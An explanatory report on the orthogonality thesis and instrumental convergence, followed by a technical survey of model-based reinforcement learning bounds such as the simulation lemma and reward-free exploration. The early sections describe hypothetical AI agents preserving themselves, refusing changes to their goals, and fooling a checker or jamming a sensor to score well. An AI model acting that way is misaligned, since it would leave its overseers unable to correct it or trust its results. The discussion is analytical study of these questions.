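Hume also held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action requires a desire as well. If he was right, an agent could learn every moral truth and still not care. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepts Hume's view as support for his argument but doesn't depend on it. He argues that even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might also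 be built so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to what we call beliefs and desires.

Bostrom gave the best-known version of the thesis, which is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it can have. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and his examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

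Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use. An agent couldn't function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. This complexity condition limits the resources needed to evaluate an outcome, whereas Yudkowsky's condition limits those needed to find a good policy, which can be enormous even when evaluation is easy.

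Armstrong argues for the thesis largely by spelling out what someone who denies it has to believe. There must be some goal G that no efficient real-world program could pursue. A human society that badly wanted to build such a program would have to fail, even with a million years and vast resources. The society couldn't even pursue G itself, however strong its incentives. If G is making paperclips, this is very hard to believe, since we already have paperclip factories.

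He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. A program of merely human intelligence with goal G could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to and pick the one that best achieves G. Together they would make a very capable planner for G, so anyone who thinks G can't be combined with great intelligence has to explain why nobody could build the oracle. This is the planner from the start of the report, with its causal model in a separate system. But the program can ask only about options it has generated, and it may never generate the best plan. To close this gap in the argument, the oracle would have to search for plans as well as predict their results.

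Another of Armstrong's arguments makes the paid worker part of the machine. People threatened with a gun will work hard at almost anything, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. A program could contain both a threatened part and a part that makes the threat. The second part needs only enough intelligence to check whether the work is getting done. But the threatened part would do just as well by fooling the checker, so the combined system would pursue whatever satisfies the check, which may not be the intended goal.

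### Where curiosity and self-preservation come from

A common objection is that an agent interested only in paperclips would never study electromagnetism, so more curious agents would outdo it. Yudkowsky replies that the objector has noticed that studying physics eventually leads to more paperclips. An agent that predicts at least as well as the objector would notice this too, and would study physics for that reason. Studying physics would then be an instrumental goal, one the agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal.

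Self-preservation can arise in the same way. Suppose a machine's utility function counts only the paperclips it makes, not its own survival. The machine makes 100 paperclips a day and will break down for good after four days' work unless it first spends a day on repairs. If it plans ten days ahead, it can expect 400 paperclips without the repairs and 900 with them, so it makes the repairs. If it plans three days ahead, it can expect 300 without the repairs and 200 with them, so it lets itself wear out. It would make the same choices if it produced staples and its utility function counted those instead.

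Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would share a number of instrumental goals, including staying in existence, keeping their final goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Whether an agent has reason to pursue each of these depends on its circumstances. For example, an agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

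A separate love of science could handicap a planner whose goal is paperclips, because it would lead the planner to study things that yield no paperclips. A built-in drive might save the computation of repeatedly working out that science is useful, but a planner can also save that effort by storing the conclusion and reconsidering it only when something relevant changes. Whether a built-in drive still has an advantage depends on how much computation the planning takes.

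Keeping one's goals works similarly. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he expects that taking it would lead to more deaths, which he doesn't want. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become a benefactor of humanity, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

Bostrom describes cases in which an agent would change its goals. It might come to value keeping promises for their own sake, so that others who can inspect its goals will deal with it. This would get the man in Parfit's desert a ride to the city. An agent might also want to have certain goals, as some people want to become more compassionate. It may also delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and is unlikely to affect a decision.

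### Goals that fall outside the claim

Nobody can plan for a contradiction, such as Yudkowsky's example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Paying someone to do it wouldn't help, because no policy leads to that outcome. Armstrong thinks an agent could still have such a goal. It could set out to disprove a basic rule of logic, and it would soon see that this amounts to proving logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

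Other goals are consistent but intractable. Suppose an agent wants a digital description of the quantum state of the universe to have a SHA-512 hash of zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard function that converts any file into a string of 512 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. The goal is easy to state, but we wouldn't know how to start pursuing it, even for a fortune.

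Some goals concern how the agent thinks as well as what it brings about. Yudkowsky's example is "Make paperclips, but for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips." Two agents could make the same number of paperclips and only one achieve this goal, because their reasons differ. Yudkowsky limits the thesis to goals that don't specify how the agent must think.

Yudkowsky tries to keep the thesis's many exceptions from reducing it to the claim that agents can pursue whatever goals agents can pursue. He measures a goal's difficulty only by how hard it is to find external actions that achieve it. If agents could easily find ways to make paperclips but had peculiar trouble continuing to want them, that trouble would count against the thesis, and he couldn't defend it by reclassifying paperclips as an intractable goal.

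### Valuing the world rather than a sensor

The agent's design imposes a different limit. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It considers every computable hypothesis about what produces its inputs, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. The reward is a number it receives with its other inputs. No computer could run AIXI, but a variant, AIXItl, limits the running time and length of the programs it considers.

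Armstrong cites AIXI as evidence for orthogonality, because it will maximise whatever reward signal someone gives it. Yudkowsky cites AIXItl as a design that can't have just any goal. It can value only direct functions of its sensory data, and it would be hard to rebuild it to value, say, large diamonds in the outside world. Both points are correct, because the design accepts any reward signal, but maximising a signal about diamonds is different from valuing the diamonds themselves.

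Suppose a grower has a gauge that shows at the end of the season whether the harvest was good. Water is free, and she has time either to water the field whatever the weather or to jam the gauge so that it always reads "good", but not both.

| Plan | Chance of a good harvest | Chance that the gauge reads "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Water the field | **0.75** | 0.75 |
| Jam the gauge | 0.50 | **1.00** |

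She waters if her utility depends on the harvest, but jams the gauge if her utility depends on the gauge. Her model predicts both columns correctly, so she isn't confused in either case. In the influence diagram, the arrow into the utility node comes from the harvest in the first case and from the gauge in the second.

With x standing for a sequence of sensor readings and s for a state of the world, the two planners compute

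sensor planner: Σₓ P(x | do(π)) · U(x)

world planner: Σₛ P(s | do(π)) · U(s)

The second sum is harder to set up. The planner never observes s directly, so its model must represent the harvest separately from the reading. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict inputs, and two programs can make the same predictions with very different internal workings, so there is no one place to look for diamonds in all of them. The utility function also has to pick out the right part of the model. If the planner later adopts a better model with different basic concepts, it has to translate its goal into those concepts. Bostrom notes that an agent might rewrite its goal this way when its ontology, its account of what exists, changes. For example, a planner that defined diamonds by how carbon atoms bond would have to translate its goal if atoms were no longer basic in its new physics.

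In the paid-agent argument, the worker already knows what a paperclip is and can ask the aliens whether an odd case counts. An unpaid agent has nobody to ask. A defender of orthogonality can reply that anything able to predict how many paperclips a policy would produce must already have some concept of a paperclip. That seems right, and it is enough to support the claim that the agent is possible. But the builder would still need a way to find that concept in a learned model and attach a utility function to it.

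### The triviality objection

Rohin Shah has raised a different difficulty, which is that we can describe any behaviour as maximising a utility function. For any policy, we can define a function that gives 1 whenever the agent does what the policy says and 0 otherwise, and the policy maximises that function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, and notes that others had made the same point before Shah. An earlier draft of Armstrong's paper, also called *General purpose intelligence*, even used this point to support orthogonality, remarking that any agent that makes finitely many decisions maximises some utility function. The published version relies on measurable goals.

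Shah criticised an argument based on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Some people had inferred that a highly intelligent agent would have coherent preferences, so it would maximise expected utility, and therefore it would pursue goals in the way that makes powerful AI worrying. Shah replied that the last step doesn't follow if twitching also maximises expected utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this reasoning as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals.

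The objection is also a problem for the orthogonality thesis. If every behaviour has its own utility function, the claim that an agent could have any utility function means only that an agent could behave in any way. To make a stronger claim, we have to restrict the thesis to compactly evaluable functions, which a short, fast procedure can compute without a table of all outcomes. Such a function is informative if it predicts the agent's behaviour better than an equally short list of its actions would.

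Saying that an agent maximises a simple utility function can rule out almost all of its possible policies. Suppose an agent faces 100 situations and has two options in each. It has 2^100 possible policies, or about 10^30. Only 2^20 utility functions, about a million, can be written in 20 bits in a language chosen beforehand. If we hold the causal model fixed and have a rule for breaking ties, each function picks out one policy, so at most about a million policies maximise one of these functions. A policy chosen at random would have less than one chance in 10^24 of being among them.

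The grower's utility function passes this test. It assigns 1 to a good harvest and subtracts the price of water. With her four harvest probabilities, we can use it to predict which policy she will follow at almost any price. We can't use Shah's construction to predict what she will do at a new price, because we have to know what she does at that price before we can write the function down.

The count depends on the language, since a strange enough language could have a short name for one particular series of twitches, but not for most of them. Armstrong avoids this problem with a rougher test. An agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, which a robot that twitches at random would not do. If an agent ends up making ice cream wherever it begins, we can assume ice cream is among its goals.

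Shah's objection still holds against the inference he criticized, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't require an agent's utility function to be short, or to concern results in the world rather than the agent's own movements. The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on that inference, because it is about which goals an intelligent agent could have and doesn't claim that every intelligent agent has a goal.

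### Whether intelligence includes judging ends

Some philosophers would deny that a paperclip maximiser is intelligent, because they think real intelligence includes seeing which ends are worth pursuing. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational.

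Bostrom grants this, but he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Parfit's man could have plenty of that skill, and might use it to schedule his operations efficiently for Tuesdays. Yudkowsky adds that if a machine can build structures around stars to collect their energy, refusing to call it intelligent won't change what it can do.

The objection is more interesting as a claim that an agent unable to judge its ends would also be worse at choosing means than as a dispute about a word. Armstrong mentions the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that any agent that doesn't respect the freedom and well-being of others is being inconsistent. If Gewirth was right, a ruthless planner has made a logical mistake. But that mistake wouldn't necessarily make it worse at making paperclips, since people with inconsistent views on ethics can still build sound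 bridges.

Armstrong also considers the possibility that all superintelligent systems made by people would end up with one of a small set of goals. This would require that builders with some other goal always fail, even if they know about the tendency and do everything they can to prevent it. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be at chess before it started feeding the hungry. He admits that his argument is weaker against the milder claim that some large categories of goals are out of reach.

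As further evidence, Yudkowsky points to formulas researchers have written for agents that optimise any goal, given enough computing power. By early 2017 the most advanced of these agents could reason about themselves and keep their goals, but their computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. With growth of that kind, increasing the size from 5 to 6 raises the number of steps from 4 billion to 18 billion billion. The formulas refute the claim that every possible mind must share some goal. They don't show whether all goals remain equally available to agents that have to fit on a real computer, although, as Yudkowsky says, nobody has given a reason to expect that only benevolent agents could be made efficient.

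### Values that change with understanding

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the idea that all intelligent agents end up with the same goal. She calls her alternative the obliqueness thesis. She argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't bring all agents to the same ones, because minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that thought doesn't change.

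One of her arguments is that observers can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by looking only at its choices. For example, suppose two growers must decide whether to buy water, at a price of 0.22, before they see the weather. The first thinks dry and wet seasons are equally likely. With the benefits of watering as before (0.4 in a dry season, 0.1 in a wet one), she expects to gain 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.22 = 0.03, so she waters. The second thinks two seasons in three are dry, but cares half as much about everything that happens in dry seasons, including water bills. Her expected gain is 2/3 × 1/2 × (0.4 − 0.22) + 1/3 × (0.1 − 0.22) = 0.02, so she waters too. Her score for any plan is two thirds of the first grower's, so they always rank plans the same way.

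But they will agree only until they learn something. After many seasons, the second grower finds that only half are dry. Her expected gain from watering becomes 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.18 − 1/2 × 0.12 = −0.015, so she stops, while the first grower keeps watering. Beliefs and values therefore do differ, at least in a planner that stores them separately, because evidence about the weather changes the probabilities but not the utilities. Taylor doubts that human brains store them separately, and she may well be right, but that wouldn't show that no planner could.

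Her argument from ontology is harder to answer. People state their goals using the concepts they have, and they replace some of those concepts as they learn more. If no translation into the new concepts is clearly the correct one, an agent that becomes more intelligent has to make a choice about its values that its old values don't settle. The diamond planner had this problem. The defender of strong orthogonality could say that the paid worker has the same problem with her instructions, so it is part of what makes the goal itself difficult. But then some goals, such as those stated in the vocabulary of a mistaken theory, are harder for intelligent agents than they first appear.

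*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* builds on Taylor's view. It accepts that the paperclip maximiser shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but rejects the further assumption that an agent would keep such a crude goal through unlimited self-reflection. Under the Gandhi argument, an agent has a reason to keep its goal, but it may not know how. Gandhi knew what the pill would do, whereas an agent rewriting its own program might not foresee how the changes would affect what it wants.

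Yudkowsky reports a more specific doubt from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, though he notes that he may not be quoting him exactly. Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some tractable goals can survive reflection in powerful systems with limited computing power, though he doesn't think this is the most likely possibility. Such a system might retrain parts of itself, and it might be able to supervise the retraining properly only if the goal is a direct function of sensory data. It could more easily check whether a retrained part obtains high readings than whether the part still pursues what the readings represent. If so, goals like human welfare might not survive.

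That would refute the strong thesis but not the weak one, and it would give no reason to expect intelligent machines to be kind. Yudkowsky replies to doubts about reflection by citing the work on agents that keep their goals. Every specification of such an agent so far leaves the choice of utility function open. But these agents need so much computation that the work doesn't yet answer a worry about systems with limited computation.

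### What can exist and what training produces

The thesis is that at least one design exists for each suitable goal. It doesn't cover how common such designs are or which of them anyone will build. Bostrom states that even if we knew how to make a superintelligent agent, giving it a goal of our choice might be difficult. He expects it to be easier to build one that calculates the decimals of pi than one with human values. Armstrong expects a particular team to build the first AI systems, using particular methods to aim at a small region of possible goals. The team might miss that region, or hit it and discover that it had chosen the wrong one. He thinks that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't give an AI good goals.

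Training can also favour some goals over others that are just as simple to state. Taylor gives an example in *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*. Suppose we want a program to learn by trial and error to beat the video game Minecraft. Rewarding it only when it wins fails in practice. The program is much more likely to win if we reward it for things that help along the way, such as exploring and gathering resources, even though these rewards don't measure winning.

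A planner with a good model of the game would need only the goal of winning, and would adopt exploring as an instrumental goal. But a program that starts with no model and almost never wins by accident gets hardly any reward to learn from. The example therefore shows that one common way of producing capable agents works better when the designers aim at something other than winning. A program trained this way can keep gathering resources when it no longer needs them to win. The example doesn't show that an agent devoted only to winning is impossible, or that it would play badly once built.

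## Proofs that one accurate model serves every objective

The argument about paid and unpaid paperclip makers assumed that their predictions were right. A real planner has to learn its causal model, and the model will be somewhat wrong. The same small errors might be harmless for one objective and ruinous for another. For Markov decision processes, a theorem from reinforcement learning (the study of how programs learn to act from rewards) sets one limit on the loss that holds for every objective.

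Suppose the grower's model puts the chance of a good harvest in a dry season at 0.26 without watering and 0.54 with it. The true chances are 0.2 and 0.6, so each estimate is off by 0.06. If watering costs 0.3, she leaves the field dry because the model predicts a gain of only 0.28. The true gain is 0.4, so she loses 0.10 every dry season. The same faulty model still leads to the correct choice if water is free (she waters) or if a grower wants the harvest to fail (that grower leaves the field dry).

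An agent with a different objective could lose a little more than 0.10, but no more than 0.12 if the objective scores the harvest between 0 and 1 and subtracts a known price for water. The worse option can look better only if the model overestimates its score or underestimates the other option's. Each estimate is off by at most 0.06, so the two errors together can hide a gap of at most 0.12.

### The simulation lemma

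The version for many steps is called the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* while proving that an agent in an unknown Markov decision process can find a near-optimal policy after a reasonable number of actions. Earlier results for the general case had guaranteed success only in the long run.

For each state and action, the transition model has a row of probabilities, one for each possible next state. P denotes the true probabilities and P̂ the model's. Suppose the absolute errors in each row add up to at most e. (Each of the grower's dry-season rows has two entries that are off by 0.06, so its total error is 0.12.) Suppose also that the plan covers H steps and that the planner knows the rewards, which all lie between 0 and 1.

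Take any policy, and let V_h(s) be the total reward it can expect from state s with h steps left. Let V̂_h(s) be the model's prediction of the same quantity. If the policy chooses action a in state s, then

V_h(s) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{h−1}(s′)

V̂_h(s) = r(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · V̂_{h−1}(s′)

where the sums run over the next states s′. Subtracting the first line from the second, the reward cancels and the rest separates into two parts:

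V̂_h(s) − V_h(s) = Σ (P̂ − P) · V_{h−1}(s′) + Σ P̂ · (V̂_{h−1}(s′) − V_{h−1}(s′))

The left-hand sum is the prediction error caused by the present row. Probabilities in a row add up to 1, so any excess the model gives to some next states must be taken from others, and it can misplace at most e/2 of the probability. The remaining rewards total between 0 and h − 1, so this changes the prediction by at most e(h − 1)/2. The right-hand sum is an average of the errors over the remaining h − 1 steps.

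Each extra step therefore adds at most e(h − 1)/2 to the error. With one step left there is no error, because the planner knows the reward. Adding up the contributions for h = 2 to h = H gives

e/2 × (1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = eH(H − 1)/4

With e = 0.01 and H = 10, the model misjudges every policy by at most 0.225, out of a possible total of 10.

This also limits the planner's regret. The planner chooses the policy that scores best in the model. The model's score may be up to 0.225 too high for that policy and up to 0.225 too low for the truly best one, so the regret is at most 0.45. In general, it is at most eH(H − 1)/2. Lobel and Parr (2024) give the same argument in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, limiting regret to twice the largest error in evaluating a single policy.

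The bound does not depend on which reward function the planner uses, and this is what it means mathematically for one model to serve every objective. Even if someone who knows where the model's errors are chooses the rewards after the model is fixed, the planner will still come within 0.45 of the best possible total.

### What the bound allows

The bound limits the absolute loss, not the loss as a fraction of the best achievable value. Suppose an objective assigns utility 1 if a particular state holds at the last of ten steps, and 0 otherwise. The values of different next states never differ by more than 1, so each of the nine transitions adds at most e/2 to the error. With e = 0.01, the regret is at most 0.09. If the best policy succeeds 95% of the time, the planner succeeds at least 86% of the time. But if the best policy succeeds only 5% of the time, a planner that never succeeds still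 satisfies the bound.

This matters for unusual goals. A model that gives zero probability to a 1-in-200 event can have a row error of only 0.01. That error would make no noticeable difference to most planners, but a planner whose only goal was to bring about that event would rate all its options equally.

The formula is also too loose for long plans. For 1,000 steps with e = 0.01, it allows a policy's value to be off by 2,497.5, although the total reward can't exceed 1,000. Lobel and Parr trace this to the proof, which adds another e/2 of misplaced probability at every step, even after the model has misplaced all of it.

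They keep track of the overlap instead, meaning the probability that the model and the truth assign to the same states. At least a fraction 1 − e/2 of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − e/2)^t remains. The expected reward at that step can be wrong only by the part that doesn't overlap. For a plan of H steps, the error is then at most

Σ [1 − (1 − e/2)^t], for t from 0 to H − 1

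| Steps | Largest possible total | Original bound on the error | Bound from overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.225 | 0.222 |
| 100 | 100 | 24.75 | 21.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,497.5 | 801 |

Lobel and Parr show that no better bound is possible without further assumptions, using an example with two states, one that pays 1 and one that pays 0. In the real process, an agent in the paying state stays there forever. In the model, it falls into the other state with probability e/2 at each step and never returns. The model's error equals the bound. With a maximum row error of 0.01, the model underestimates the total over 1,000 steps by 801. Under the original formula, keeping the error within 1% of the maximum over 1,000 steps requires row errors of about 0.00004.

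Mistakes about the rewards cause less error. If each reward is off by at most 0.01, these mistakes add at most 0.1 over ten steps and at most 10 over 1,000 steps.

Overlap also limits the error for objectives that score a whole history, such as having exactly one good harvest in ten years. The model's distribution over ten-step histories overlaps the true one by at least (1 − e/2)⁹. With e = 0.01, the model's expected score is therefore off by at most 0.044 for any rule that scores histories between 0 and 1.

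### Exploring before anyone names the goal

The simulation lemma assumes the agent already has an accurate model. Kearns and Singh's agent explores to score well on a particular reward function, so it may learn little about states that are irrelevant to that reward. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) asked how much an agent has to explore if it is given its objective only afterwards.

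The setup has two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts in the environment for a number of episodes of H steps each and records the states and actions, but sees no rewards. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function, possibly chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and has to find a good policy from its records alone. It may then have to do the same for more reward functions.

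The new grower earlier in the report could learn the effect of watering by tossing a coin each season. But random actions aren't enough when reaching some states takes a precise series of actions. Suppose a corridor has 20 rooms, each with one door that leads forward and one that leads back to the start. An agent that picks doors at random gets through all 20 rooms about once in a million attempts.

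So Jin and colleagues' agent makes up its own rewards. For each state and each step of the episode, it defines a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It then runs an existing learning algorithm, EULER, on this reward to find the policies most likely to reach the state. Once there, it picks an action at random so that it tries them all. After doing this for every state, it repeatedly draws one of the policies it has collected, follows it for an episode, and records the episode. It builds the model by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state in these records.

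Some states are nearly impossible to reach whatever the agent does, so the agent can't learn about them accurately, but it can ignore them because they add so little to its expected reward. Let S be the number of states, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the error we will accept. Jin and colleagues ignore a state at a given step if no policy reaches it at that step with probability above ε/(2SH²). There are at most S × H pairs of state and step, and each adds at most H to the total reward when it occurs, so the ignored pairs together add at most ε/2 to the expected reward. With 100 states, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the agent can ignore a state at a given step if no policy reaches it then more than once in 200,000 episodes on average.

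For all the other states, the records provide good coverage. No policy takes a given action in one of them more than 2SAH times as often as the exploring agent did, where A is the number of actions. Jin and colleagues prove that with enough episodes, the model then misjudges every policy by at most ε under every reward function. If the planner's own search falls short by up to ε in the model, the final regret is at most 3ε, because the model can misjudge both the chosen policy and the best one. (How much computation the search needs is a separate question.)

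Ignoring logarithmic factors, the main term in the number of episodes is on the order of H⁵S²A/ε². This term doesn't grow with the number of objectives, and the same set of records can be used for all of them.

### The price of preparing for everything

Jin and colleagues also prove that any method with this guarantee needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes. If the agent knows its reward function in advance, SAH²/ε² episodes are enough. Preparing for every objective therefore takes about S times as many episodes as preparing for one.

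The extra factor arises because different objectives depend on different parts of a row. An agent with one known objective needs only one number per row, the average value of the next state after that action. If the objectives are unknown, it needs the whole row of up to S probabilities.

The proof uses a state from which each action can lead to any of many final states, all with nearly equal probability. Suppose a later objective gives a reward of 1 for half of these final states and 0 for the rest. To choose a good action, the agent must know which one is slightly more likely to reach that half. There are very many ways to pick half the states, and an agent that can choose well for nearly all of them must know almost all of the actions' transition probabilities. Jin and colleagues then build a process with many such states, each of which the agent must study separately.

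An agent that estimates a row of 100 probabilities by counting needs up to about a million tries of that action in that state to bring the row's total error down to 0.01. A model with 100 states and four actions has 400 rows, so estimating all of them this accurately takes up to about 400 million tries.

Still, ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with 100 states would need about as much data to prepare separately for 100 objectives as to prepare for every possible objective at once. One use Jin and colleagues have in mind is helping designers who keep adjusting a reward function until a program behaves well, which can take many versions. They leave open whether an agent could use less data if it only had to serve a short list of objectives fixed beforehand.

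Later methods have closed most of the gap between the upper and lower bounds. Zhang, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, list improvements that reduce H⁵ to H⁴, H³ and finally H², which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The H² result applies when the transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode.

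### When there are too many states to count

These results are useless for a robot with a camera, which will hardly ever see the same image twice. S is then astronomically large, and S²A is even larger. To do better, the agent has to assume something about how states resemble each other.

One common assumption is that a short list of d numbers, called features, describes each state and action well enough that transition probabilities and rewards are both weighted sums of them. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for this case that needs on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes, however many states there are. The guarantee covers only later objectives that are weighted sums of the features, so it excludes any objective that depends on a detail the features leave out.

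Zhang and colleagues avoid this restriction by assuming that the true transition model is a weighted mixture of d known models. For example, a grower might know how crops behave on each of five soil types but not how her field combines them. She needs to learn only five weights, and can then plan for any reward function. This takes on the order of H⁴d(H + d)/ε² episodes.

In Chen, Hu and colleagues' *Near-Optimal Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs with Plug-in Solver* (2021), the exploring agent passes on only its finished model, without its records. Any planner that finds near-optimal policies in the model will then produce policies that are near-optimal in the real process, which is close to having one model serve every objective. Exploration takes about d²H³/ε² episodes when d is larger than H and ε is small enough, and the paper proves that no method can do substantially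 better. One step of the exploration requires finding the predictions the agent is most uncertain about, among all possible predictions, which is hard to compute in general. A known shortcut makes this step manageable when the number of states is finite, but it needs d times as much data.

Wang and colleagues also have a negative result. Suppose that for each objective, the features are good enough to express how valuable each action is under the best policy, but not to express the transition probabilities. The agent then needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially, even if nothing in the environment happens by chance. With such a deterministic environment and an objective known in advance, it needs far fewer. So it isn't enough that every objective has a simple solution. To prepare for objectives it hasn't heard yet, an agent exploring in the ordinary way needs some simple description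 of how the world responds to its actions. (A simulator that can start from any state the agent asks for removes the difficulty in the deterministic case.)

### A version for causal models

Richens and Everitt prove a related theorem for causal models that, like the grower's, multiply one factor for each variable. Suppose the model includes every common cause of its variables, and each conditional probability is within a small ε of the truth. Then for any utility function that depends only on the model's variables and the agent's decision, the regret of the decision that is best according to the model grows at most in proportion to ε.

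The proof bounds the error at each step of the calculation. If each factor is off by at most ε, their product is off by at most a multiple of ε plus much smaller terms. To condition on what it has observed, the agent divides by the probability of the observation, which is off by a similar amount. Expected utility is an average of utilities weighted by the resulting probabilities, so its error is also proportional to ε. The agent can therefore choose a worse option only if the errors are at least as large as the difference in expected utility between the options.

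Unlike the simulation lemma, this theorem also covers changes to the environment. If someone tells a planner that a mechanism has changed, the planner can replace that mechanism's factor and keep the others. A planner with only a table of transition probabilities may have to relearn much of it.

Richens and Everitt don't give a number for the multiple of ε, and it can be large. Suppose a barometer gives a certain reading in 2% of dry seasons and never in wet ones. A grower who sees it can be sure the season will be dry. If her model puts the probability at 1% for both, each number is off by only 0.01, but the reading leaves her with even odds. Dividing by the probability of the reading magnifies the errors, because that probability is as small as the errors themselves.

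They also restrict their results to decisions that don't affect the rest of the environment, such as whether to buy insurance against drought. This excludes most Markov decision processes, as well as watering, which affects the harvest. The proof doesn't seem to need the restriction, since the effect of watering is one more factor in the product, and the simulation lemma already covers Markov decision processes.

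### When the errors are uneven

All these guarantees require the model to be accurate wherever a policy might lead, apart from states that are too hard to reach to matter. To see what happens otherwise, it helps to know exactly when an error does harm. Lecture slides by Jamieson write the simulation lemma as an equation instead of a bound. For a plan of H steps, the same idea gives

error for a policy = sum over steps of the average of Σ (P̂ − P) · V(s′)

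where the average is over the states that the policy would visit according to the model, and V is the true value of what follows. An error therefore does no harm if the policy avoids the state concerned, or if the next states that the model confuses are equally good for the objective in question. Errors can also cancel.

A model learned from someone else's behaviour is usually accurate about what they often did and inaccurate about the rest. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the lemma for such models, which bounds the error using the model's average error on its data and the difference between the new policy and the policy that collected the data. A model of the old owner's field might do very well on average because he nearly always watered in dry seasons. A grower with the opposite objective would want to leave the field dry in those seasons,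 and only 50 of the old owner's 1,000 records would help her.

Search makes this worse, because a planner picks the policy whose predicted utility is highest, and that is often a policy whose utility the model overestimates. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse.

Suppose a grower tests soil additives that all do nothing, so their true value is 0. Each test gives an estimate with random noise, measured here in standard deviations. Any one estimate is right on average, but the highest of ten is about 1.5 on average, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2. If she picks the additive with the highest estimate, she will be disappointed, even though no other additive would have been better.

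The curse affects her choice when she knows some options better than others. Suppose she also has an additive that growers have tested for years, and it is truly worth 1. If she compares it with three useless additives that she has tested only once, about 40% of the time she will choose a useless one because it looks better. With ten useless additives this happens 82% of the time, and with 1,000 it is practically certain.

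A planner that searches thousands of possible plans in a learned model is in the same position. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported an example from the video game Doom. They trained a model of a level in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player, then searched for controllers that survived as long as possible inside the model. Some of the controllers moved in ways that kept the model's monsters from ever firing. These controllers did very well in the model but badly in the real game, where the monsters fired anyway.

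This is consistent with the simulation lemma. The lemma covers every policy, including the one the search picks, but its e is the largest error in any row. If the model is off by 0.01 in nearly every row and by 1 in a few, e is 1 and the guarantee is useless.

### Making a planner less easily fooled

One remedy is shrinkage, which means moving each estimate towards what was plausible before the test, and moving it further if the test was noisy. Suppose the grower believes that new additives have an average effect of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With noise of standard deviation 1, she should multiply each new estimate by

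0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

An estimate of 3.2 shrinks to about 0.64. The estimate for the well-tested additive has little noise, so it stays close to 1 and she chooses that additive. If her prior beliefs are accurate, the shrunken estimate for the option she chooses is right on average, however many options she compared.

Shrinkage depends on her prior beliefs, which may be wrong. Her estimate for a new additive that was truly worth 3 would typically shrink to 0.6, and she would pass it over. Shrinkage also doesn't improve the choice when every estimate has the same prior and the same noise, because it scales them all equally. A planner that compares long policies can do the equivalent by averaging each policy's value over many possible models, weighted by their probability, but this can take a lot of computation.

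Pessimism subtracts a penalty for uncertainty instead. Suppose the planner knows that its estimate V̂(π) of each policy's value is within u(π) of the truth, and picks the policy with the highest V̂(π) − u(π). Call its choice π̂ and the truly best policy π*. Then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − u(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − u(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2u(π*)

so the regret is at most twice the uncertainty about the best policy. The planner can be hopelessly wrong about other policies without losing anything by it. An ordinary planner's regret can be as large as u(π*) + u(π̂), and its search tends to lead it to policies for which u(π̂) is large.

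If the grower subtracts 3 from the estimate of every barely tested additive, the highest estimate among 1,000 useless ones falls from 3.2 to about 0.2, and she chooses the additive worth 1. But she would also usually reject a new additive worth 3, and she would never discover the mistake because she would never use it. While Wang and colleagues' agent explores, it instead adds a bonus for uncertainty, since surprises do it no harm at that stage. Pessimism also weakens the claim that one model serves every objective. A pessimistic planner does well for objectives whose best policies resemble the data, and may do badly for the rest.

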